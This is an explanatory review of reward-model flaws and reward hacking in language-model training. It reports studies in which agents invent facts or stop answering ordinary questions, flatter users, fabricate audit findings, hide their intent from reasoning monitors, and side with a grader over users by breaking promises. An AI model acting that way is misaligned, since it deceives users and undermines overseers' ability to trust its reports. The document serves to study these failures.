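The regressional shortfall is also the easiest to correct. *Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests using Bayes' rule, which here means discounting each score for its likely error. Discounting every score by 20% improves the forecast but leaves the ranking, and therefore the choice, unchanged. The correction can change the choice when some scores are noisier than others. For example, if average quality is zero, a familiar output with a score of 2 and a 20% discount has an expected quality of 1.6, while an unfamiliar one with a score of 2.5 and a 50% discount has an expected quality of 1.25. To make this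 correction, the developer must already know which scores are unreliable.

### What it takes for quality to fall

For the ideal policy under a KL penalty, there is an exact condition. Let $U$ be the proxy score, $V$ the true quality, and $\lambda = 1/\beta$, so that a larger $\lambda$ means a weaker penalty. The policy weights each output by $e^{\lambda U}$, and differentiating its average quality for a single prompt gives

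$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[V] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_\lambda}(U, V).$$

Weakening the penalty therefore raises true quality while score and quality are positively correlated among the agent's current outputs, and lowers it once that correlation turns negative. In the three-reply example, the correlation is +0.59 under the reference policy and −0.49 by the time β is 1, because high-scoring outputs are increasingly reply C. A test set drawn from the reference policy can measure only the first correlation.

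The condition also supports the strongest argument for the opposing view. If score and quality are positively correlated initially, some amount of optimisation must improve quality, however flawed the score is elsewhere.

### Almost every proxy can be hacked

Skalse and colleagues call a proxy reward unhackable if no change of policy that raises it lowers the true reward. They showed that such proxies are rare in environments with finitely many states and actions, provided the available policies include an open region, where the agent can adjust its probabilities slightly in any direction. Under these conditions, unless one of the two rewards is constant, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all the policies exactly as the true reward does.

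The proof uses the fact that expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each state. If we treat these frequencies as coordinates, each reward has a direction in which it increases. When two rewards have different directions, some small step raises one and lowers the other, and an open region has room for that step. Considering only near-optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't prevent this, since those sets contain open regions too.

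Exceptions exist when the agent has only finitely many policies. In one published example, a robot should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point, but the proxy leaves out the kitchen. If the robot must either always or never clean each room, raising the proxy never lowers the true reward. This changes if the robot can also act at random. Always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the attic half the time is worth 0.5 by the proxy and 1.5 in truth. Cleaning the attic 60% of the time and nothing else is worth 0.6 by both. Switching from the first plan to the second therefore raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

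But nothing pushes the robot to make that switch. If it maximised the proxy, it would clean the attic and the bedroom every time and have no reason to avoid the kitchen. Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition is strict and that a hackable proxy is "far from a guarantee of hacking". They cite earlier experiments in which optimising hand-built proxies led to hacking in five of nine cases. The theorem supports the argument's conclusion that quality can fall, but not a prediction that it will.

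### Errors that a KL penalty does not contain

Developers hope that a KL penalty will limit the damage from a flawed score. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) showed that whether it does depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential as $t$ grows, as with financial returns. If the scores of the reference policy's outputs are heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average score while its KL divergence from the reference policy stays arbitrarily close to zero.

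We can construct one by picking a threshold $t$ and raising the total probability of all outputs that score above $t$ to $1/t$. These outputs then contribute at least 1 point to the average score, whatever $t$ is. The table gives the KL divergence this requires for a heavy tail, where the original chance of exceeding $t$ is $1/t^3$, and for a light tail, where it is $e^{-t}$.

| Threshold $t$ | New chance of exceeding it | KL divergence, heavy tail (nats) | KL divergence, light tail (nats) |
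|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.013 | 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.0017 | 1.00 |

With the heavy tail, the same contribution to the score requires less divergence as the outputs get more extreme. Raising the probability to $10/t$ would contribute 10 points, and the divergence would still shrink towards zero as $t$ grows. In the last row, the agent behaves normally 99.99% of the time, so if true quality is light-tailed, its average hardly changes. The agent then gets a high score with almost no real improvement.

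This result doesn't require the errors to be independent of quality, but it shows only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues think that training with a fixed penalty will more likely produce a different policy, and a bounded reward rules the problem out. In the outcome they describe, quality also returns to its starting level rather than falling below it. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which over-optimising is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They too prove that the tail of the error distribution determines which form occurs.

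### Light tails are not enough

Kwa and colleagues also show that if the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, loosening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit. Roughly, the weight $e^{\lambda U}$ splits into one factor for the error and one for quality, so training favours good outputs just as it would without the error.

Much depends on whether the error is independent of true quality. In a counterexample from the same paper, true quality has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Scores for outputs within 1 point of average quality have a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2, and all other scores are exact. The errors average zero at every level of quality, and the distributions of quality and error both have light tails. The table shows what happens if a developer accepts only outputs above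 a minimum score.

| Minimum score | Average true quality |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| 0 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 0.32 |

As selection gets stricter, average quality rises and then falls by more than half, because mediocre outputs whose scores are raised by error displace the good ones. Under still stricter selection, the average slowly climbs towards 1, the top of the range where scores are noisy. The paper gives this limit as 0, but among outputs with noisy scores, the better ones need smaller errors to pass. So even a proxy with no bias and no extreme errors can produce a decline if it is less reliable for some outputs than for others. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives a formal account without the independence assumption.

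### A guarantee from correlation

*Correlated Proxies* starts from the correlation $r$ between proxy and true reward under the reference policy, and assumes only that it is positive. Let $\Delta U$ and $\Delta V$ be the changes in average proxy and true reward, and $\sigma_U$ and $\sigma_V$ the standard deviations under the reference policy. Then

$$\frac{\Delta V}{\sigma_V} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\Delta U}{\sigma_U} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

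The chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ measures how far the new policy has drifted from the old one. It is the ratio of new to old probability, averaged over the new policy's behaviour, minus 1. For agents that act over many steps, each probability is that of reaching a situation and taking an action in it, so the divergence would detect the insulin agent's gradual drift.

The proof splits the standardised proxy into $r$ times the standardised true reward and a remainder. The remainder has mean zero and variance $1-r^2$ under the reference policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, changing the policy can shift the remainder's mean by at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$. Any proxy gain beyond that amount must come from the true reward.

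Suppose $r = 0.9$ and the proxy rises by one standard deviation. If $\chi^2$ is 1, the true reward must rise by at least 0.63 standard deviations. If $\chi^2$ is 9, the bound allows it to fall by up to 0.34.

Chi-squared divergence also penalises policies that largely escape the KL penalty when the tails are heavy. In the heavy-tailed construction above, as $t$ rises from 100 to 10,000, the KL divergence falls from 0.08 to 0.0017 nats, while $\chi^2$ rises from about 100 to about 10,000.

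The guarantee requires estimating the correlation $r$ from a sample of true rewards, and the weaker the correlation, the stronger the penalty has to be, as *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) sets out. For any $r$ below 1, there are also environments where a better policy exists but the bound never rises above zero. The definition of reward hacking in *Correlated Proxies* requires the agent to do worse than the reference policy, so an agent that is well past its peak performance but still better than when it started doesn't count as reward hacking.

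In the traffic simulation, the reference policy's true reward was −2,280. Optimising average speed without restriction lowered it to −57,380, while optimising with the best chi-squared penalty raised it to −1,150. Training directly on the true reward reached −930. A language-model experiment, which used a larger reward model's score as the true reward, showed the same pattern on a smaller scale. True reward fell from 16.37 to 9.16 without a penalty and rose to 16.94 with the best chi-squared penalty. The best KL penalty reached 16.81, and the gap between the two penalties was within the variation between runs. The researchers chose the best penalty strengths by checking the true reward, which a developer normally can't do.

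### The case for using a flawed proxy

These experiments support both the optimists and the pessimists, since the same flawed proxies improved an agent when there were limits and ruined it when there were none. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that developers, with some care, had usually avoided reward hacking in practice.

Distrusting the score too much can also make an agent perform worse. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compared ordinary PPO with a method that judges each policy by the worst plausible reward model. Gold reward peaked at 0.79 with the cautious method and at 1.20 with PPO, so trusting a flawed score worked better than assuming the worst about every score, at least if training stopped at the peak.

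There is little direct evidence on whether heavy tails are a practical danger in real reward models. Kwa and colleagues examined two open models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, with 7 billion. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model were roughly normally distributed, with no sign of a heavy tail. Its scores for strings of random words and word fragments were harder to interpret, because high scores were more common than a normal distribution would predict.

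The researchers also searched for text with an unusually high score. The best they found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but the chat model had almost no chance of writing it. If the model wrote this text 1% of the time, that would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02.

Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove it, and a more powerful search might find worse cases. If the finding holds generally, heavy tails don't explain why quality fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Kwa and colleagues think the likelier explanation is that errors and quality are not independent, because the features that earn an undeserved high score may also make an output worse.

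## What agents learn from errors in the score

Two reward models can be equally accurate on a test set and still teach agents opposite bad habits. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* showed this with small open models. (In economics, rent-seeking means gaining income without producing anything of value.) The researchers used two agents, a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters and a Llama model with 1 billion, and built a proxy reward model on each of the same two base models.

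Two larger reward models, with 8 billion parameters each, labelled the comparisons that the proxies learned from, and their average score was the gold reward. After training on 3,000 comparisons, the Qwen proxy picked the better of two new outputs 79.8% of the time. The Llama proxy needed 20,000 comparisons to reach the same accuracy. The researchers trained each agent against each proxy for 600 steps, using RLOO with a light KL penalty, and ran each of the four combinations three times.

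Proxy scores kept rising while gold scores levelled off. The researchers put both scores on the same scale and calculated what share of the proxy gain had no matching gold gain. If the proxy score rises by 2 standard deviations and the gold score by 1, the share is half. By the end of training, this share was 41% to 43% for the Qwen agents and 61% to 66% for the Llama agents. The researchers think the Llama agents did worse because they started from a weaker model, which limited how much real quality training could add. They think the KL penalty is why gold scores levelled off instead of collapsing.

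### Inventing facts or avoiding questions

The researchers then asked the agents 300 questions about studies, laws, novels, prizes, towns and companies that don't exist, such as the "Mazzarstead Seed Sovereignty Act of 2014". An honest agent would say it can't verify the item. They also asked 300 ordinary factual questions, both on their own and with a user suggesting a wrong answer.

| Agent | Ordinary questions answered correctly | Ordinary questions left unanswered | Invented details about nonexistent things | Effect of a wrong suggestion (points) |
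|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before training | 41% | 10% | 83% | +57 |
| Qwen, trained on the Qwen proxy | 35% | 10% | 97% | +49 |
| Qwen, trained on the Llama proxy | 21% | 67% | 17% | +52 |
| Llama, before training | 35% | 21% | 95% | +64 |
| Llama, trained on the Qwen proxy | 30% | 10% | 100% | +67 |
| Llama, trained on the Llama proxy | 2% | 98% | 30% | +60 |

The last column gives the increase in the share of replies that chose a wrong answer when the user suggested it, counting only replies that chose either that answer or the right one.

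Both agents already invented details most of the time, and training on the Qwen proxy made them do so nearly every time. Training on the Llama proxy sharply reduced inventions, and a developer who tested only for made-up facts would have called that progress. But these agents also stopped answering ordinary questions. They typically explained how to look up the answer instead, and the Llama agent got only 2% right.

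The proxies' scores explain much of this. Among the agents' replies before training, the Qwen proxy scored those with invented details 0.46 to 0.73 standard deviations higher than those that admitted uncertainty, while the gold models scored them 0.80 to 1.12 standard deviations lower. The Llama proxy gave both kinds of reply from the Qwen agent similar scores before training, but after training it scored replies with invented details about half a standard deviation lower.

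The Llama agent trained with the Llama proxy fits this pattern less well. On the agent's early replies, the proxy also scored inventions 0.56 higher than honest uncertainty, yet the agent learned to avoid answering. Perhaps the proxy scored advice on how to look something up higher than either, in which case comparing only those two kinds of reply would have led to the wrong forecast.

The gold models that produced the labels scored inventions low, so the labels weren't at fault. But the training prompts rarely asked about things that don't exist, so the comparisons gave the proxies little evidence about how to score invented answers, and each extrapolated differently. This is consistent with Christian and colleagues' finding that reward models inherit values from their base models. The base models may not be the only cause of the difference, though, because the two proxies also learned from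 different amounts of data. The researchers also trained agents against only one proxy of each kind, so another Qwen proxy might have encouraged different behaviour.

When an agent and its proxy were built on the same base model, the agent didn't make larger score gains that weren't matched by real improvement. Proxies did score outputs from their own family about 0.1 standard deviations higher, but this bonus was there before training.

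### Longer and tidier

Some of the unbacked gain came from features that have little to do with content. To measure the effect of formatting, the researchers used a program to strip headings, bullets and similar formatting from each reply without changing the words, then rescored it. Formatting accounted for 35% of the unbacked gain for the Qwen agent trained on the Qwen proxy and 8% for the Llama agent trained on the same proxy. With the Llama proxy, formatting accounted for at most 4% and lists of outside resources for about 5%, which fits the habit of telling users where to look.

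The Qwen agent learned its formatting habit during training. When the researchers instead used the proxy to choose among up to 256 replies from the untrained agent, formatting contributed nothing to the part of the proxy score's gain that the gold score didn't match. At step 100 of training, formatting still raised the gold score more than the proxy score, but by step 600 this had reversed. A test of the reward model on the starting agent's outputs would probably have missed the problem.

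Replies got longer in all four combinations. The largest increase was from 218 to 847 tokens (words or word fragments), when the Qwen agent trained on the Llama proxy. The three runs of each combination produced replies of different lengths to the same prompts, so the researchers could estimate how scores varied with length. They associated 14% to 30% of the unbacked gain with longer replies. This is a correlation, and it overlaps with formatting, since adding a bulleted list also makes a reply longer.

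Both proxies gave longer replies higher scores for both sets of agents, but gold scores rose slightly with length for the Qwen agents and fell slightly for the Llama agents. The researchers suspect that the Qwen agents were elaborating and the Llama agents were padding. Length and the features that the program could strip out together account for at most about half of the unbacked gain, so much of that gain probably comes from content, including the invented facts.

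The same formatting tendency appears in public models. In three series of open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the rate of formatting rose by 15 to 24 percentage points during training on preferences, then stayed flat during training on verifiable rewards. This suggests that the tendency comes from preference data rather than from reinforcement learning in general. It doesn't prove that the extra formatting was a mistake, because many people like lists.

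### Why sycophancy grew in one case and not another

Sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy) hardly changed in the experiment. The agents were already easy to sway before training, and their susceptibility moved by no more than 9 points in any combination. Replies that adopted the user's wrong answer got nearly the same proxy scores as replies that didn't (differences of −0.21 to +0.18 standard deviations), but their gold scores were 0.40 to 1.43 lower.

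The proxies couldn't detect sycophancy, so their scores gave the agents no incentive to become more or less sycophantic. An error that a reward model doesn't detect can therefore stay at its initial level, while an error that it scores highly grows. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* conjectures that sycophancy would have grown too if the proxies had given higher scores to agreement.

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, caused it to flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. The signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes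 rate agreeable replies higher. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Changes to a score that look harmless separately can together reward the wrong behaviour. Suppose the primary signal gives a candid reply 2 points and a flattering one 1 point, while user ratings give them 1 and 3. If the score is changed so that user ratings make up 30% of the total, the candid reply still wins by 1.7 to 1.6. Suppose a second change adds 0.2 to the flattering reply. With this change alone, the candid reply would win by 2 to 1.2. With both changes, the flattering reply wins by 1.8 to 1.7, and training starts to push the agent towards flattery.

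OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in advance seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the evaluations used in the launch decision measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update anyway because of the users' response, and began withdrawing it three days after the rollout was complete. The advance test had the same weakness as the new reward signal, because both relied on whether users liked the replies.

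The explanation is plausible and fits the experiment, but it is OpenAI's own account, given after the event. The company didn't describe retraining the model without the user ratings, so nobody outside it can tell how much the ratings contributed.

### The goblins

After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's replies, and "gremlin" 52% more common. The words spread further with later models. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company found the cause.

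One of the personalities that ChatGPT users could choose, called Nerdy, was instructed to be playful and to undercut pretension. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so mentions were about 78 times as frequent per response with this personality as without it.

The researchers then compared outputs from training that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets they audited, the reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the creature outputs higher. Nobody had intended to reward creature metaphors specifically, but they were one form of the playful style that the signal was supposed to reward.

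The reward applied only when the agent had the Nerdy instructions, but during training, mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without those instructions. The model uses the same weights for every prompt, so a style rewarded in one setting can easily appear in another. The habit also spread through later training, because developers reuse a model's outputs as examples. OpenAI found many such mentions in the examples for GPT-5.5, which never had the Nerdy personality yet used the words more than GPT-5.4 did.

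OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, so the company added an instruction to suppress mentions of goblins in Codex, its coding agent.

Finding the cause of this habit took several months and more than one investigation, even though anyone could detect it by counting a word. Habits like unwarranted confidence or leaving out awkward facts are much harder to count, and could spread in the same ways without anyone noticing.

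### Traits that spread without a reward of their own

OpenAI's comparison doesn't show whether the word "goblin" itself raised the score or only appeared in playful replies that would have scored well without it, but the effect on training is the same either way. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) describes this effect with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology.

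Let $s(y)$ be the amount of some trait in an output $y$, such as 1 if it mentions a goblin and 0 if not. Let $\omega(y)$ be the output's probability after an update divided by its probability before. The new average of the trait is the old average of $\omega s$, and $\omega$ itself averages 1, so the change in the trait is

$$\Delta T = \mathbb{E}[\omega s] - \mathbb{E}[s] = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s).$$

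A trait becomes more common if the outputs that have it tend to gain probability, whatever the reason for the gain. (Traits inside the network, such as how strongly it represents a concept, need a second term, because an update can change the trait in the same output.)

Suppose half of an agent's replies are playful, and an update makes each playful reply 1.2 times as likely and every other reply 0.8 times as likely. If 10% of all replies mention goblins and all of these are playful, the share that mention goblins rises to 12%, although no score depended on goblins. If goblins were equally common in playful and serious replies, the share would stay at 10%.

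Soubki and colleagues first checked this in a small artificial setting with 512 prompts and 16 possible replies to each. The reward depended only on the quality of a reply, but they varied how common another trait was among the good replies. The trait spread when it was positively correlated with quality and declined when the correlation was negative.

They then trained a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included an answer attributed to another person. The reward depended only on whether the agent's own answer was correct, so the score contained no errors. The researchers varied how often the suggested answer was right during training, from 10% to 90%. To measure sycophancy, they paired each of 512 test questions with two different wrong suggestions and checked whether the agent's answer changed to match. Agents trained with suggestions that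 were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test.

"Hitchhiking" is a slightly generous description of that result, because the agents had learned a shortcut that worked on the training questions. A suggestion that is right half the time beats guessing among four options, so following it directly earned reward on questions that the small model couldn't solve. Still, the experiment shows that a perfectly accurate reward can teach sycophancy if users are usually right in training.

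The equation is true by definition, so its close fit to the measurements shows mainly that a moderate sample of outputs is enough to estimate it. Developers need the updated policy to calculate $\omega$, so they can use the equation to explain changes that have already happened but not to predict new ones. Its practical use is in auditing, where a developer could track many traits during a run, including some that nobody meant to reward.

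Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for quantifying the training pressures that make a trait more common. The hope is that developers who know which pressure produces a bad trait can remove that pressure instead of training against the trait itself.

### Scoring the agent's account of its work

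Some signals are based on what an agent says about its work, which the agent can change without changing the work. If a penalty depends on the agent admitting something, the agent has a reason to stop admitting it. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* cites Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), who found that optimising a model against a monitor of its written reasoning teaches it to hide its intent.

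A learned judge can create the same problem when it scores an agent's report. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, to investigate other AI systems for hidden bad behaviour. One version rewarded investigations by how concerning their findings were. Another graded them pass or fail on systems in which the researchers had planted a behaviour. The auditors learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions they hadn't established. The pass-or-fail auditor became aggressive and manipulative, and the auditor rewarded for concerning findings tended to pressure its targets into confessions.

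The auditors did much better when a judge compared two investigations of the same system and half of the training used systems with nothing planted in them, so that false alarms were penalised. The resulting auditor scored 99.6 out of 100 for avoiding false alarms, and its overall score matched that of Claude Opus 4.6, a larger model. The same small model had learned to fabricate evidence under one reward and to run controlled experiments under another, so a lack of ability doesn't explain the fabrication.

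### Do agents come to aim at the grader?

An agent can acquire all of these habits without a concept of a grader. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* reports a search for text addressed to the grader, which found none. This fits the argument in *Reward is not the optimization target* that training reinforces whatever produced a high score and need not make the score a goal. But larger models contain a lot of information about how developers train and test them, and some might learn a more general strategy of working out what the grader scores highly and producing it.

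Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The grader may be a reward model, a set of unit tests or a monitor. The definition covers agents that value approval for its own sake and agents that seek it for another purpose, such as avoiding further modification.

Reward-seeking is hard to detect because, when the grader rewards the behaviour developers intend, a reward-seeker acts the same way as an agent that wants to do what they intend. The researchers therefore changed what the agent believed about the grader. They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of synthetic documents, such as memos, news articles and style guides. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) and users who prefer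 ordinary loops. For the other copy, the preferences were swapped. The documents never described an AI model acting on these preferences, so the agent couldn't imitate one.

If $R$ is the rate at which a copy uses list comprehensions, the measure of reward-seeking is

$$\Delta = \operatorname{logit} R(\text{grader wants them}) - \operatorname{logit} R(\text{users want them}),$$

where the logit is the natural logarithm of the odds. Rates of 80% and 30% give $\ln 4 - \ln 0.43 = 2.2$. A positive number means that the agent sides with the grader. Using odds keeps the measure sensitive near the extremes, since going from 98% to 98.7% counts as much as going from 50% to 60%.

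The documents had to give the grader and the users conflicting preferences. In early trials, they described only one party's preference, and the method failed because the agents inferred everyone else's preferences from it. An agent told only that graders reward comprehensions may reasonably conclude that users like them too. The researchers also tested the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to please the grader, the users and OpenAI's leadership, respectively. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trying to please.

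They then applied it to unfinished versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. Their choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little.

In another test, about honesty, the agent made an explicit promise to a supervisor and could then complete a coding task only by breaking it. The documents said either that the grader rewards task completion while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, or the reverse.

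| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's behaviour depended heavily on what it had read about the grader, and it often made the choice explicit in its written reasoning. In a separate example, a user asked for an odd number, but attached data revealed a grader that rewarded even ones, and the model ignored the user's request. The researchers picked this example because it was striking, but in tests designed to reveal such behaviour, both versions took actions aimed at the grader in about 40% of attempts.

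### Innocent readings

These results can be read in less worrying ways. The late version already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it read any documents, so being told that the grader rewards completion didn't make it less honest. Its behaviour changed when it was told that the grader rewards honesty. For the early version, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its starting point, probably because both discussed honesty at length. The comparison between the two sets still shows that what the models were told about the grader affected the late version more than the early one.

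Later versions might also just be better at recalling and applying information from the documents. If so, they should have become more sensitive to every party's preferences, but the coding tests showed little sign of this. Or the documents about graders might have been more persuasive in a way nobody noticed. Højmark and colleagues matched the documents for length, tone and variety but accept that they can't rule this out.

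The behavioural test also can't show what happens inside the network. For that, Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's findings that Claude Fable 5 represents training environments differently depending on how exploitable they are, and that suppressing its internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward. This is good evidence that such a representation can help a model earn reward, but it doesn't show that approval is the model's ultimate aim.

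Training an agent to cheat appears to strengthen its tendency to follow the grader's supposed preferences. A version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to exploit its tests shifted its behaviour towards those preferences by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. Developers who tolerate cheating on coding tests may therefore be teaching agents habits that extend beyond coding.

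But reinforcement learning doesn't always increase reward-seeking as it did in o3. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after training on verifiable rewards, and didn't find the effect. This was a course project on one model, so we can't tell from it whether o3 is unusual or Olmo's training was too limited to produce the effect.

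Differences in how varied the training is may explain such differences. *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to argue that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely. If 60 rewarded attempts all come from one environment, a trick that works only there can be reinforced 60 times, as often as a general strategy of working out what the grader checks. If the attempts are spread evenly over 20 environments, each local trick can be reinforced only three times, while the general strategy can still be reinforced 60 times. In the toy model, even a very rare tendency to reason about reward comes to dominate if training is diverse enough.

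Doing what the developers intended is also a general strategy, and it earns as much reward as reward-seeking wherever the grader rewards intended behaviour. Redwood Research considers it far from certain that agents will come to seek reward or something close to it. The outcome depends largely on how often training rewards an agent more for satisfying the grader than for doing the task properly, and flawed reward models create such cases.

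Retraining in a changed environment, the usual remedy for a wrongly learned goal, may not work on an agent that seeks reward. If an agent has learned to run to the right instead of collecting the coin, developers can move the coin and train the agent again. A reward-seeking agent that knows the grader rewards coins would collect the coin wherever it was. It would earn full reward in every new environment where it correctly guessed what the grader rewards, leaving no error for training to correct.

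## Testing a reward model before training on it

Training an agent is expensive, so developers want to know beforehand whether a reward model is good. "Good" could mean that its scores agree with judgements it wasn't trained on, that an agent learns quickly from it, or that its scores stay reliable while an agent optimises them. A reward model can do well by one of these measures and badly by another.

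### Agreement with held-out judgements

The usual test is pairwise accuracy. Developers set aside $N$ preference pairs, score both replies in each pair, and count how often the chosen reply $y_c$ scores higher than the rejected reply $y_r$:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[r(x_i, y_{c,i}) > r(x_i, y_{r,i})\big].$$

The bracket equals 1 if the inequality holds, whether by 0.01 or by 5, and 0 if not, so random guessing gives 50%.

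As with the InstructGPT labels, disagreement among people limits how accurate any model can be. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites an agreement rate of only about 63% on a widely used Anthropic dataset.

Many reward model benchmarks use pairs of replies in which one is clearly wrong. *RewardBench* (2024) established this format with prompts on chat, reasoning and safety, each with one chosen and one rejected reply. Developers often took the good reply from a strong language model and the bad reply from a weak one, so a reward model could score well just by recognising the strong model's style.

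*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) removed this shortcut by having the same model, GPT-4o, write both replies in most pairs, with a subtle error in one of them. One correct reply explains that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" makes it wrong, but one reward model tested scored the two versions 4.48 and 4.47. It scored a longer version with the same error 4.66.

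Each prompt has a correct reply and a wrong one, both written in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. Pairing every correct version with every wrong one gives nine comparisons. Three are "easy" (the correct reply has the richer style), three are "normal" (the styles match), and three are "hard" (the wrong reply has the richer style). The reward model with the best overall average in 2024 got 89.0% of the easy comparisons right but only 46.6% of the hard ones, which is worse than guessing.

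Newer models do much better. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) lists 91.9% on easy comparisons and 70.1% on hard ones for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, so style still makes a difference of more than 20 points. The hard score can be misleading on its own. One model in the 2024 test got 69.4% of the hard comparisons right but only 57.5% of the easy ones, which suggests that it gave plain replies higher scores rather than ignoring style.

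*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the test harder by using one correct reply and three wrong ones for most prompts, so guessing scores 25% on these prompts. Some of the added difficulty comes from the format. If a reward model scored the correct reply above each wrong one 90% of the time, independently, it would score it above all three only 73% of the time. About 70% of the 1,865 prompts are questions from real users that had not appeared in earlier tests. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the original benchmark.

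One of RewardBench 2's six categories covers questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong should be larger than the spread among the right answers. Suppose "green" scores 5, "red" scores 2 and "brown" scores 1.5. The ranking is correct, but an agent trained on these scores would gain 3 points by switching from "red" to "green" and only 0.5 by switching from "brown" to "red".

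In *Skill-RM* (2026), the paper's own judge, built on a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters, had the best score on RewardBench 2, at 85.0%. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a scalar model less than a third of that size, scored 84.1% and had the best average on RM-Bench, 92.8% against 91.5%. These averages hide large differences between skills. Malik and colleagues found that the same Skywork model was right 98.4% of the time on whether a reply stayed on topic, but only 66.3% of the time on whether it obeyed an exact instruction, such as avoiding the letter "u". *LegalRewardBench* (2026) cites separate benchmarks for retrieval, agent tasks and law as evidence that results depend heavily on the domain.

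A high score on these benchmarks is good evidence that a reward model can spot the kinds of error they contain when judging similar replies. The evidence is weaker if developers have tuned their models to the benchmarks. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the old and new versions of RewardBench matched less well for other developers' models than for the models they had trained themselves, which may be a sign of such tuning.

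### Do better scores give better agents?

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, tested the link by training an agent with each of nine well-known reward models and letting the public judge the agents. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 replies to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model picked the best reply and a lower-ranked one for every prompt. The researchers then used DPO to train a separate copy of the Llama model on each reward model's pairs. They put the nine agents on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous models' replies, and collected 12,190 votes.

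The agents' ratings ranged from 1172 to 1216, compared with 1178 for the model before training. Four of the nine reward models produced an agent that was no better than the original, within the margin of error. The lowest-rated agent came from the largest reward model, which had 340 billion parameters.

The researchers compared these ratings with many possible test scores, which they published as a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations. Plain pairwise accuracy on 16,038 earlier votes from the same website predicted the ratings best, with a correlation of 0.77. The correlation rose to 0.80 when they judged each reward model mainly by its weakest prompt categories instead of its average. They suggest that an agent can exploit a weakness in any one area during training.

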